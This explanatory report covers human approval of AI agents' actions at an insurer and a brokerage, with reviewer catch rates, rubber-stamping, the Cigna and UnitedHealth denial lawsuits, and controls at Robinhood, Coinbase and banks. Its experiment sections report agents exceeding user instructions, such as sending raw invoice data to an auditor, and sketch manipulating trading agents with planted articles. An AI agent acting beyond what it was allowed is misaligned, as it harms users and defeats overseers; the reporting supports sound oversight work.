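The approval should cover exactly the payment the handler sees on the screen. In payload-bound approval, when the handler approves a payment, the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the claim number, payee, account and amount. It stores the hash with the handler's identity, the time and a random single-use number. Just before the money leaves, the payment system computes the hash again. If the amount has changed from $1,500 to $1,600, or one digit of the account is different, the two hashes differ and the payment fails. The single-use number prevents anyone from using the same approval to pay the claim twice.

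Approving a goal, such as "settle this claim", would let the agent choose the amount and payee afterwards. For a trade, the approval needs to allow for small price changes. If a customer needs $20,000 for a house, the adviser could approve the sale of $20,000 of one named fund at no less than 99% of the price shown on the screen.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that the approver also sign the action with a personal cryptographic key, so that others can later check who approved what. The proposal is an individual draft with no standing as an internet standard. A signature would prove which handler approved the payment, but not that they had read the file.

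In UT Austin's example, an approval expires after 15 minutes. Facts can change even in that time, so the software should check them again just before the agent acts. The policyholder may have changed her bank details, or another system may already have paid the claim. If so, the agent has to prepare a new request and the handler has to review it.

#### When nobody answers

A request for approval needs its own deadline, separate from the 15 minutes that follow an approval. The SAFR white paper from Singapore, as Boksic quotes it, describes escalation today as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, then using a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. IMDA also recommends refusing by default when no approver is available.

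Blocking works well for a rebalance, because the agent can propose it again the next day at a new price. It works less well for a claim, because if the payment waits for a week, the family with the broken kitchen is little better off than if the insurer had refused it. The insurer could pass the request to another handler after two hours and to the claims manager after four, and keep the claim open until one of them decides. It should never approve or deny the claim just because a deadline has passed. For a family that needs a hotel tonight, a duty manager could use an emergency route with stricter identity checks, full logging and a review the next day.

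#### When two people must agree

A second review is worth its cost only if it prevents enough loss from errors that the first review missed. If the first handler catches 60% of wrong payments and the second independently catches 60% of the rest, the second review is worth adding for payments above $2,500. If the second handler mostly trusts the first and catches only 20% of the rest, the threshold rises to $7,500. The second handler should therefore decide before seeing the first handler's decision.

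UT Austin recommends two-person approval, or an emergency procedure, for irreversible or destructive actions. The insurer could require two-person approval for its largest claims and for releasing payments held at the daily ceiling. Both firms should require it for any change to the policy engine's limits.

### Reviewing actions, plans, samples or exceptions

A person doesn't have to approve each action separately. IMDA describes levels of human involvement, from approving everything an agent does to observing it and auditing the results. The table compares four arrangements, based on eight minutes per review and six productive hours per reviewer per day.

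| Form of review | Reviewers the insurer needs | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment or denial | 45 | Can stop any single error | Costly, and reviewers see one case at a time |
| Approve a plan | Depends on how many actions each plan covers | Shows the combined effect of several actions | Fails if the plan leaves details to the agent |
| Check a 5% sample afterwards | 3 | Measures the error rate | Comes too late to stop a payment |
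| Escalate exceptions, 30% of claims | 14 | Puts staff time where errors are likely | Lets unflagged errors through |

If the adviser wants to raise the $20,000 for the house purchase through four weekly sales, approving them as one plan works well. The reviewer then does one review instead of four and can see how the sales will affect the whole portfolio. The plan has to name each fund, amount and date, or the reviewer is approving only a goal. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a plan before approving it, which may be quicker than refusing it and waiting for another.

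Some firms will want standing approvals for routine actions. AWS accepts these if each covers a specific operation and the firm can revoke it. It would exclude higher-risk operations or have someone reconfirm their approvals regularly. It also advises against approving all future operations of one type regardless of their details. For example, the insurer could give standing approval for a $90 monthly storage bill on one long-running claim, but not for storage bills in general.

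In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, DX Research Group argued that review afterward may be enough for lower-risk uses, while material or irreversible actions need limits or prior approval. Checking a sample of claims stops few errors. If 40 of the insurer's 2,000 daily claims are wrong, a 5% sample contains about two of them, and a handler who catches 60% finds roughly one. Over 20 working days, though, the handlers find about 24 errors, which may be enough to show that the agent keeps mistaking leaks for bursts.

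Escalating exceptions works only as well as the rules that choose them. Suppose the insurer flags 30% of claims because they are large, unusual or likely to be denied, and 5% of those are wrong. If the overall error rate is still 2%, only about 0.7% of the unflagged claims are wrong. With a 60% catch rate, reviewing a flagged claim saves more than it costs for claims above $400, while the threshold for unflagged claims is $2,800. Good flags therefore let the insurer review some small claims and skip many larger ones.

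Swiss Re's claims tool is more selective. It raised more than 1,000 alerts for possible irregularities in its first year, PYMNTS reported, or roughly one for every 40 corporate claims. The number of alerts doesn't show how many irregularities the tool missed.

### How many reviewers a gate needs

Under its current policy, the insurer sends about half its claims to a person. At eight minutes each, 1,000 reviews a day take 133 hours, so the insurer needs 23 reviewers with six productive hours each. If it improved its flags, raised the payment limit for unflagged claims and brought the share down to 30%, the remaining 600 reviews would take 80 hours and require 14 reviewers. The insurer would also have to reset its hourly and daily ceilings, since the agent would be paying out more.

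If the share doubles to 60%, perhaps because managers add flags after a fraud, and the insurer hires nobody, the 14 reviewers still have 84 hours between them, so each claim gets 4.2 minutes. A storm that doubles the number of claims would have the same effect. The insurer would need 27 reviewers to keep eight minutes for each claim.

Reviewers may catch fewer errors when more claims are flagged. In the example above, the original 600 flagged claims contain 30 errors, and reviewers with eight minutes per claim catch 18. The extra 600 claims come from the group that is rarely wrong, so they add only about four errors. If the shorter review time cuts the catch rate from 60% to 50%, reviewers catch 17 of the roughly 34 errors. They also stop more valid claims. An insurer that wants to add a flag should either hire more reviewers or remove a flag that rarely turns up errors.

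If the insurer lets the queue grow instead, policyholders wait longer. Each day 1,200 claims arrive and the team has time for only 630 full reviews, so 570 are left over after the first day. By the end of a five-day week the backlog is 2,850 claims, about four and a half days' work for the whole team.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but the insurer needs to know what rate to expect. A reviewer at the 30% gate sees about 43 claims a day, of which about two are wrong, and correctly stops one or two. So approving 97% of claims would be normal for a careful reviewer, and a median review time of 40 seconds would be more worrying.

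### The dispute over scale

In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that regulatory frameworks were not built with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. She was discussing trading and payments, where she expects agents to operate at growing scale and speed.

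Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read the speech as a sign that the Bank saw a need for AI-specific rules, after years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden was more tentative, saying that more sophisticated governance "may be needed". For trading, she asked whether markets need guardrails to limit or stop activity across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also acknowledged that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so her argument is largely about future uses.

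Others want a person to approve every movement of money. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested this, and Allianz describes Nemo as working this way. The case for this is strongest where payments are hard to recover and the agents are too new for anyone to know their error rate. Having a person approve the last step also gives the customer someone to hold responsible.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent may take hundreds of steps on a claim but only one of them pays it. Having a person approve all 2,000 daily claim decisions would require 45 reviewers and cost the insurer $24,000 a day, or 0.8% of the $3 million it would pay out daily if every claim succeeded. That is expensive but possible. A surge in claims after a sudden storm would be a bigger obstacle than the ordinary cost.

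Trading can involve far more actions, with much less money at stake in each. DX Research Group's agents made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, totaling $20 million and averaging roughly $67 each. Even at two minutes per review, checking them all would have taken 80 people working every day. If 2% of the transactions were wrong, reviewers caught 60% of those and each error lost the full $67, each review would have saved an average of 80 cents. Breeden's argument is convincing for agents like these, but much less so for an insurer that makes one payment per claim.

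Cost is a common argument against requiring human approval for a broad range of actions. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, says the consultancy McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70–75% of variable run costs for a banking customer-service agent. Pan argues from this that requiring too many approvals can undo the savings from automation, and that banks should save human judgment for cases such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties. He accepts that a rarely used checkpoint may still be necessary for accountability.

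The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which gives no sample or method for it. It covers only the variable cost of running an agent, not fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Pan repeats the figure accurately and warns that it will differ between workflows, but the word "found" makes it sound more like a research result than the source supports. The figure does not directly address trades or insurance claims.

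Human oversight's share of an agent's total cost can rise without anyone doing more reviews. If an agent uses $1 of computing and $3 of oversight, oversight is 75% of the total. If the price of computing halves, that share rises to 86%, although oversight still costs $3. A firm deciding where to require human approval should therefore use the cost per review in dollars.

In its example of opening a bank account, McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of agents' runs. It estimates that the total cost per customer could fall from $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. On these illustrative benchmarks, the bank could save most of what it used to spend even if people remained a large part of an agent's running costs.

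## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The insurer's $1,000 threshold for approvals depends on handlers catching about 60% of the wrong payments they see. Rushed or bored handlers may approve nearly everything without real review (rubber-stamping). Careful handlers also make mistakes because they trust the agent too much (automation bias). Extra time may reduce rubber-stamping, but a handler with automation bias can spend eight minutes on a file and still miss the slow leak.

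Patients have sued two large US health insurers, alleging that the insurers' reviews were not real. Both cases concern whether a doctor actually made the decision, though neither involves an agent.

### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on internal records from the health insurer Cigna. The records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At the property insurer's eight minutes per review, the same cases would have taken 40,000 hours.

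PxDx is much simpler than an agent. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, and flags any mismatch. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. One director had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

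One of those denials was for a $350 vitamin D test, which Cigna called medically unnecessary although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. Few patients persist that long, and Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials. With so few appeals, its managers could not have learned from complaints alone how often the doctors were signing wrong denials.

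Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that a denial did not prevent care because the review came after treatment. When ProPublica asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna said that description was "incorrect" but declined to give details.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, alleging that it had failed to examine claims individually as state law requires. In March 2025, the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs, who were allowed to amend their claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied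 their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

The two sides were still exchanging evidence in discovery when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on August 24, 2026. They proposed deadlines of October 29 for the plaintiffs to request class certification and January 11, 2027, for Cigna to respond. The court had not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. A similar class action against Cigna was under way in Connecticut.

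### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage. They also allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, points out that the widely quoted "90% error rate" covers only the denials that patients challenged. It also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

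UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, in which care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve coverage but only physicians may deny it. The physicians review each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict. NaviHealth has about 122 of these physicians. nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge and helps coordinators choose the date of the next coverage review.

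Even on UnitedHealth's account, a prediction may affect when a physician has to decide whether to end coverage. A property insurer could have the same problem if its agent chose which claims a handler looked at first, because the agent would influence which customers waited even though the handler made every decision.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 9, 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents about the tool's design and about the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommended coverage. The magistrate judge postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes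 coverage decisions.

At a hearing on September 1, the court extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to October 14, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and noted that the court had not certified a class. HEALTH CARE un-covered described the latest filings as mostly routine, and the central allegation remains unproved.

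The evidence about naviHealth's reviews in general is better. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. It found that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission reviews in May 2023, so the finding should not count against the tool, but it is more worrying as evidence about human review.

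The 97% figure is not the share of all denials that were wrong. Across the 19 insurers, patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, so the insurers reversed about 17% of all their denials. Nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. An appeal may also include new records, in which case the first reviewer may have decided reasonably on the evidence available.

### What experiments have found

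Experiments can measure errors more directly, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labeling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable view of AI. Claims reviewers could likewise correct fewer errors if approving an AI's recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires filling in a form.

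Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the screen affects whether reviewers catch errors. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from a simulated office agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look normal.

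Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details cut this to 43%, and adding the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps cut it to 33%. Approval was lowest, at 24%, in the group that saw the same facts as those with the log, but with one sentence stating the combined effect and links to the evidence.

The benefit of the extra sentence is uncertain. After adjustment, the result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People with the fullest screens also refused slightly more legitimate requests. Still, the large gap between the barest screen and the others supports showing handlers the evidence as well as the payment.

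The extra sentence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with or without it. If an agent recorded the wrong date at first notice of a claim and used it in every later step, the error would be similarly hard to catch.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another left those decisions to an AI model. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

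The standing rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 11, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action. The people with standing rules set most of them to "ask" and then usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for making that check the default, and the testers had less to lose than a programmer at work because they were not working on their own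 projects. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for clearly dangerous commands.

| Test | People | Bad actions per session | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | 20 | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, standing rules | 35 | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Anthropic, approval of each command | 1,053 | 1 | 13.6% |

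The tasks differ too much to compare strictly, but people did worst where bad requests were rarest. This should concern an insurer, because only about 5% of its flagged claims are wrong. A handler who has just approved 19 good claims may not expect the next one to be bad.

None of these people were handling insurance claims or customers' investments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study of trained professionals, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. A claims handler who judges from a photograph whether a pipe burst suddenly does a similar job, so expertise alone may not protect the insurer. The study is less relevant to the adviser's reviewers, who can check most orders against a target and a price.

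Agents also explain their answers in fluent prose, which could make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hossain and colleagues summarize earlier research as finding that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI unless the explanations make its answers easier to check.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Earlier that year, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it had reported a figure of 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

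The figures leave out people who turned off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

Users approve 97% of requests. Anthropic suspects that many approve by reflex, but it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove the suspicion.

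Two of the insurer's handlers could have the same approval rate but catch very different numbers of errors. Suppose each reviews 1,000 flagged claims, 50 of which are wrong. The first handler reads every file and correctly refuses 30 claims. The second refuses 30 at random and catches one or two errors on average. Both approve 97% of the claims, but the first catches 60% of the errors and the second about 3%.

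A high refusal rate can also be misleading. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which may mean they read plans more carefully. But they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. When people approved actions manually, 6.3% of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% when they used the automated check. Another model graded the harm, and people chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

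### What might help reviewers

Yan's results show that sending people fewer requests, the most obvious remedy, can fail. The insurer should remove the requests that software can judge well rather than simply reduce the number. For example, a fixed rule can check whether a bank account has been on file for 30 days, which leaves the handler more time to examine the photographs.

An AI model could take over some of the remaining checks. Anthropic's automated check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but in the same evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes work. The results also come from coding, where a dangerous command is often visible in the text, and may not carry over to insurance questions such as whether a pipe leaked for months.

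Handlers could also record their own judgment before seeing the agent's. At the insurer, a handler would look at the photographs and the plumber's description, choose "sudden", "gradual" or "can't tell", and only then see the agent's conclusion. The dermatology study suggests this might work because a handler can't copy an answer that is still hidden. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes an experiment in which people anchored on a model's score and made no more accurate decisions with it than without it. Neither result shows how many errors the change would prevent, but the insurer could try it with half its handlers for a month and compare how many errors each half caught.

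Asking for written reasons may make handlers feel more accountable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with accountability. But the experiment with 2,784 people suggests this could backfire if handlers need a reason only when they reject the agent's proposal, because agreeing then becomes the easier option. When the agent proposes a payment, the handler should have to write one sentence whether they approve or reject it. When it proposes a denial, the handler should need a reason to uphold it but be able to reverse it with one click.

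A minimum review time would prevent denials at 1.2 seconds each but would do little more. Handlers can wait out a timer while reading something else. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with the full log took a median of 39 seconds per decision, while those who also saw the combined effect took 33 seconds and did not approve more unsafe requests. Improving what the screen shows therefore seems more promising than making reviewers wait. The insurer might still block approvals made in under 30 seconds, since this would add almost no delay when reviews normally take eight minutes.

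Rotating reviewers might help them catch more errors. In Anthropic's test, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is a likely cause, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The decline could be smaller for a handler who sees 43 claims over a whole day, because they work more slowly. Moving handlers to other work after 20 reviews would be easy to try, as long as someone else can keep reviewing claims.

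The effects of pay and targets are harder to study from outside a company. Cigna's scorecards counted cases, and the documents described in the UnitedHealth case tied staff discipline to a tool's predictions, but neither shows how much this changed decisions. The evidence that UnitedHealth must now produce may help. Paying bonuses for claims cleared per hour encourages rubber-stamping, and the Financial Stability Board advises rewarding the quality of reviews instead. A bonus for each refusal would be no better, because handlers would start refusing valid claims.

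### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An insurer can find out how many errors its handlers catch by putting known errors in their queue. The method is much like Anthropic's, but with cases that resemble the insurer's own work:

1. Experienced staff build test claims from mistakes the agent has made before, such as a slow leak recorded as a burst, an inflated estimate or a misread policy clause. Some should be wrong payments and others wrong denials.
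2. The claims appear in the normal queue, on the normal screen. They belong to invented policyholders, so no real customer waits because of a test.
3. The payment system recognizes each test by a code that handlers can't see. If a handler approves the claim, the system records the decision but sends no money or letter.
4. The insurer counts a catch only when the handler stops the action because of the planted error. Refusing a claim for an unrelated reason doesn't count.

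With 600 reviews a day, the insurer could plant five errors daily and reach 100 in 20 working days. This would take about 40 minutes of handlers' time each day. It shouldn't plant many more, because handlers who expect an error in every other claim, like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, may be more alert than usual. Handlers should know that the insurer runs tests, but not which claims are tests.

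If handlers catch 60 of the 100 errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. Under the earlier formula, the payment at which a review breaks even would then be between about $870 and $1,200. If the insurer planted only 20 errors and handlers caught 12, the interval would run from 39% to 78%, which is too wide to be much use in setting a threshold. If handlers caught 240 of 400, it would narrow to between 55% and 65%.

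The total can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the insurer plants 25 errors of each of four kinds:

| Planted error | Caught out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Inflated estimate | 22 |
| Repair already paid for | 20 |
| Misread policy clause | 12 |
| Slow leak recorded as a burst | 6 |

The handlers catch 60 errors in all, but they miss three-quarters of the leaks. Even allowing for the small number of tests, the true catch rate for leaks is probably below 45%. Better photographs or an inspection would probably help more than a reminder to be careful.

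The same 100 tests give very little information about individual handlers, because each of the 14 gets only about seven. A handler who caught four of seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 25% to 84%. Disciplining people on that evidence would be unfair and would encourage them to refuse anything that looked like a test.

The insurer should also plant some valid claims that look unusual, such as a genuine burst pipe with a handwritten invoice, to check whether handlers are refusing too much. A handler who refused every claim would catch every planted error but would also wrongly refuse these valid claims.

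Planted errors cover only the mistakes that someone thought to plant. The insurer should also have a senior handler review a random sample of approved claims without seeing the first decision. This can reveal new kinds of error, but it is a slow way to measure the catch rate. If handlers see 30 wrong claims among 600 and catch 18, about 2% of the claims they approve are wrong, so the senior handler would have to review about 50 approved claims, on average, to find one missed error.

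The adviser can run the same test with orders. It might plant a sale of $30,000 where the customer asked for $3,000, or a plan that sells the wrong fund to raise cash for a house. The adviser reviews far fewer actions than the insurer, so it may need several months to reach 100 tests.

The override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change, does not by itself show how well reviewers catch errors, because it also depends on how many errors the agent makes. If a new model halves the agent's errors, equally careful reviewers will override it about half as often, and a manager could wrongly conclude that they are rubber-stamping its proposals. The rate also includes overrides of proposals that were correct. Many firms will still be tempted to rely on it because their software already records it.

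A very short review time is strong evidence that no review took place, since nobody can read a claim file in 1.2 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that one did, because the handler may have been waiting for slow software or taking a break.

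## When customers connect their own agents to a brokerage account

An insurer can train its claims handlers and test how many errors they catch, but a broker cannot do either with customers who connect third-party agents to their accounts. The customer decides whether to approve each order, and the broker controls only the connection, which determines what the agent can see and which orders it can send. Robinhood and Coinbase now offer connections that let outside agents trade, while Charles Schwab and several large US banks block outside agents from moving money.

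### Robinhood's separate account

Robinhood opened its brokerage to outside agents on May 27, 2026. A customer links an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents call other companies' software. The customer then opens a separate account for the agent and puts money in it. The agent can trade only with the money in that account.

The agent can still see that money, though. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent trading $5,000 would have access to far less data. Once the data reaches the AI company, that company's terms govern it. Robinhood's credit card for agents limits access better. By default, an agent using it can access one virtual card and no other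 account information, as Robinhood (2026) explained in its launch announcement.

Robinhood's trading service began with stocks only and has since added options and crypto. According to Finder, agents still can't place multi-leg options orders, which combine several contracts, or transfer, stake or lend crypto. They also can't trade futures or event contracts. The wider choice makes the same $5,000 deposit riskier, because an option can lose all its value within days.

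How customers set up an outside agent determines whether they see an order before it goes out. They can tell the agent to show them each order first, but Robinhood warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating and placing an order, so customers may see a preview only if the agent shows them one. In that case, the preview depends on an instruction in a prompt, which the agent can misread or lose.

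Robinhood is adding a setting called Trade Approvals, which holds each order until the customer confirms it. Robinhood (2026) announced in September that the setting is on by default for Robinhood Agents, a version that runs inside the app without an outside agent, and that customers can switch it off at any time. Finder reports that the setting is still rolling out for outside agents and that some customers don't have it yet.

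The other controls work after the trade. Robinhood sends a push notification for each trade, shows a live feed in the app and lets the customer disconnect the agent with one tap. None of these helps much while the customer is asleep. Robinhood plans to let its in-app agents repeat a task around the clock. In a version that employees tested, a task could run as often as every minute, according to Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*. At that rate, it could run 480 times in an eight-hour night.

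Most customers probably don't trade nearly that often. In September, agents called Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day across more than 150,000 accounts, or about 200 times per account, but many of those calls would have been requests for data. Finder puts total trading at more than $1.6 billion for about 200,000 customers, an average of $8,000 each. If a typical order were $100, that would be about 80 orders per customer since May, or one every day or two, which the average customer could easily read.

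The tool list that Robinhood published in June has no tool for withdrawing money, so a fraudster who manipulated an agent couldn't use it to wire the deposit away. But the fraudster could profit from what the agent buys. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers". Someone who already owned such a stock could plant articles praising it, then sell as the agents bought. Requiring approval might not prevent this, because the order would match what the customer had asked for.

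### Coinbase's limits

Coinbase, best known as a crypto exchange, said at launch in June that customers could either limit an agent to an isolated portfolio, with no view of their other holdings, or let it use their main account. The isolated portfolio reveals less than Robinhood's connection does, but using the main account puts much more money at risk.

The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* describes limits that Coinbase has since added. The customer can cap the size of each trade and the total traded in 24 hours, and set a percentage loss at which the agent must stop trading. Coinbase enforces these limits on its own servers, and changing them requires the customer's password and a second login step, so an agent can't raise its own limits. This protection would fail if the customer also gave the agent control of a browser already logged in to Coinbase.

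Suppose a customer puts $5,000 in an isolated portfolio and sets limits of $100 per trade, $500 per day and a 5% loss. A faulty agent could make only five full-size trades in 24 hours. If the portfolio fell below $4,750, the agent would have to stop until the customer turned trading back on. But stopping the agent doesn't sell what it has bought, so the portfolio could keep falling, and the agent couldn't sell a losing holding even if it should.

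| | Robinhood | Coinbase |
|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can trade | The deposit in a separate account | An isolated portfolio or the main account |
| Limits | The deposit and the types of asset allowed | Size of each trade, 24-hour total and maximum loss |
| Approval of each order | On by default for in-app agents; still rolling out for outside agents | Not among the announced controls |
| Notices | A push notification for each trade and a live feed | Not among the announced controls |
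| Way to stop the agent | One-tap disconnect | Automatic stop at the chosen loss; the customer restarts trading in the app |

The two firms' controls would work well together, because a $100 cap applies even when the customer isn't monitoring the agent, and an approval step lets the customer catch a $90 purchase of the wrong stock.

Webull also accepts outside agents and lets them trade futures and event contracts, according to Finder. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps instead of connecting an outside model.

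### Schwab and the banks

In October 2026, several of the largest US financial firms announced the opposite policy. Meta had launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, several weeks earlier, and some customers were giving agents their bank passwords. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

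| Firm | Policy on outside agents | What customers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logging in with a customer's password | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | A planned connection for reading information, and Schwab's own assistant, Charley |
| Citigroup | No logging in and no transactions | Limited read-only data through approved services |
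| Bank of America | No moving of customers' money | Read-only data through authorized services |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk, under terms in effect since November 24 | Agent access, which the bank can end at any time |

Schwab's planned connection would let an outside agent look up balances and investment research but not start a transaction. It uses MCP, as Robinhood's does. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the standard doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to impose that restriction through its own permissions.

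Security is a good reason to refuse agents that log in with a customer's password, because this creates the same problems for the bank as a claims agent using a handler's login does for the insurer. So far, the blocks are mostly a precaution. Pan's (2026) *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* reports that Schwab held $13.3 trillion in client assets and was blocking only about 10 to 20 attempts a week. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the October reports do not establish widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses.

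Critics also see a commercial motive. Banks lend out customers' deposits and profit when those deposits earn little interest. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. An agent that moved $10,000 from a checking account to one of these online accounts would earn the customer roughly $320 to $490 more a year. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. Danny Lohrfink of the financial planning company Wealth.com says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that making transfers so easy is "not good business for banks".

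Charlie Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called the fear of an exodus "completely overdone", since customers can already move their money online quickly. He may underestimate how many people leave cash where it is because moving it is a chore, and an agent would do that chore for them.

A ban on shared passwords would make sense even for a bank with no cheap deposits to protect, so the commercial motive doesn't explain it. That motive could help explain why the banks haven't offered a limited way for agents to move money, such as transfers of up to $500 to an account in the customer's own name. JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to sweep customers' cash, so it doesn't seem to object to automated transfers under its own control. But Lohrfink himself wants a person to approve every trade and wire transfer, so a bank could be acting out of caution as well as commercial interest.

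Robinhood has a commercial interest in the opposite policy, because trading firms pay it for customers' orders. The Information suggests that agents' orders could be worth more or less to those firms than people's orders.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is reconsidering its 2024 rule on customers' right to share their bank data with authorized third parties, after a court blocked enforcement. The new version may settle part of the dispute by specifying whether banks can charge for access. But a right to share data would not by itself require a bank to accept payment instructions from an agent.

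### Who bears a loss

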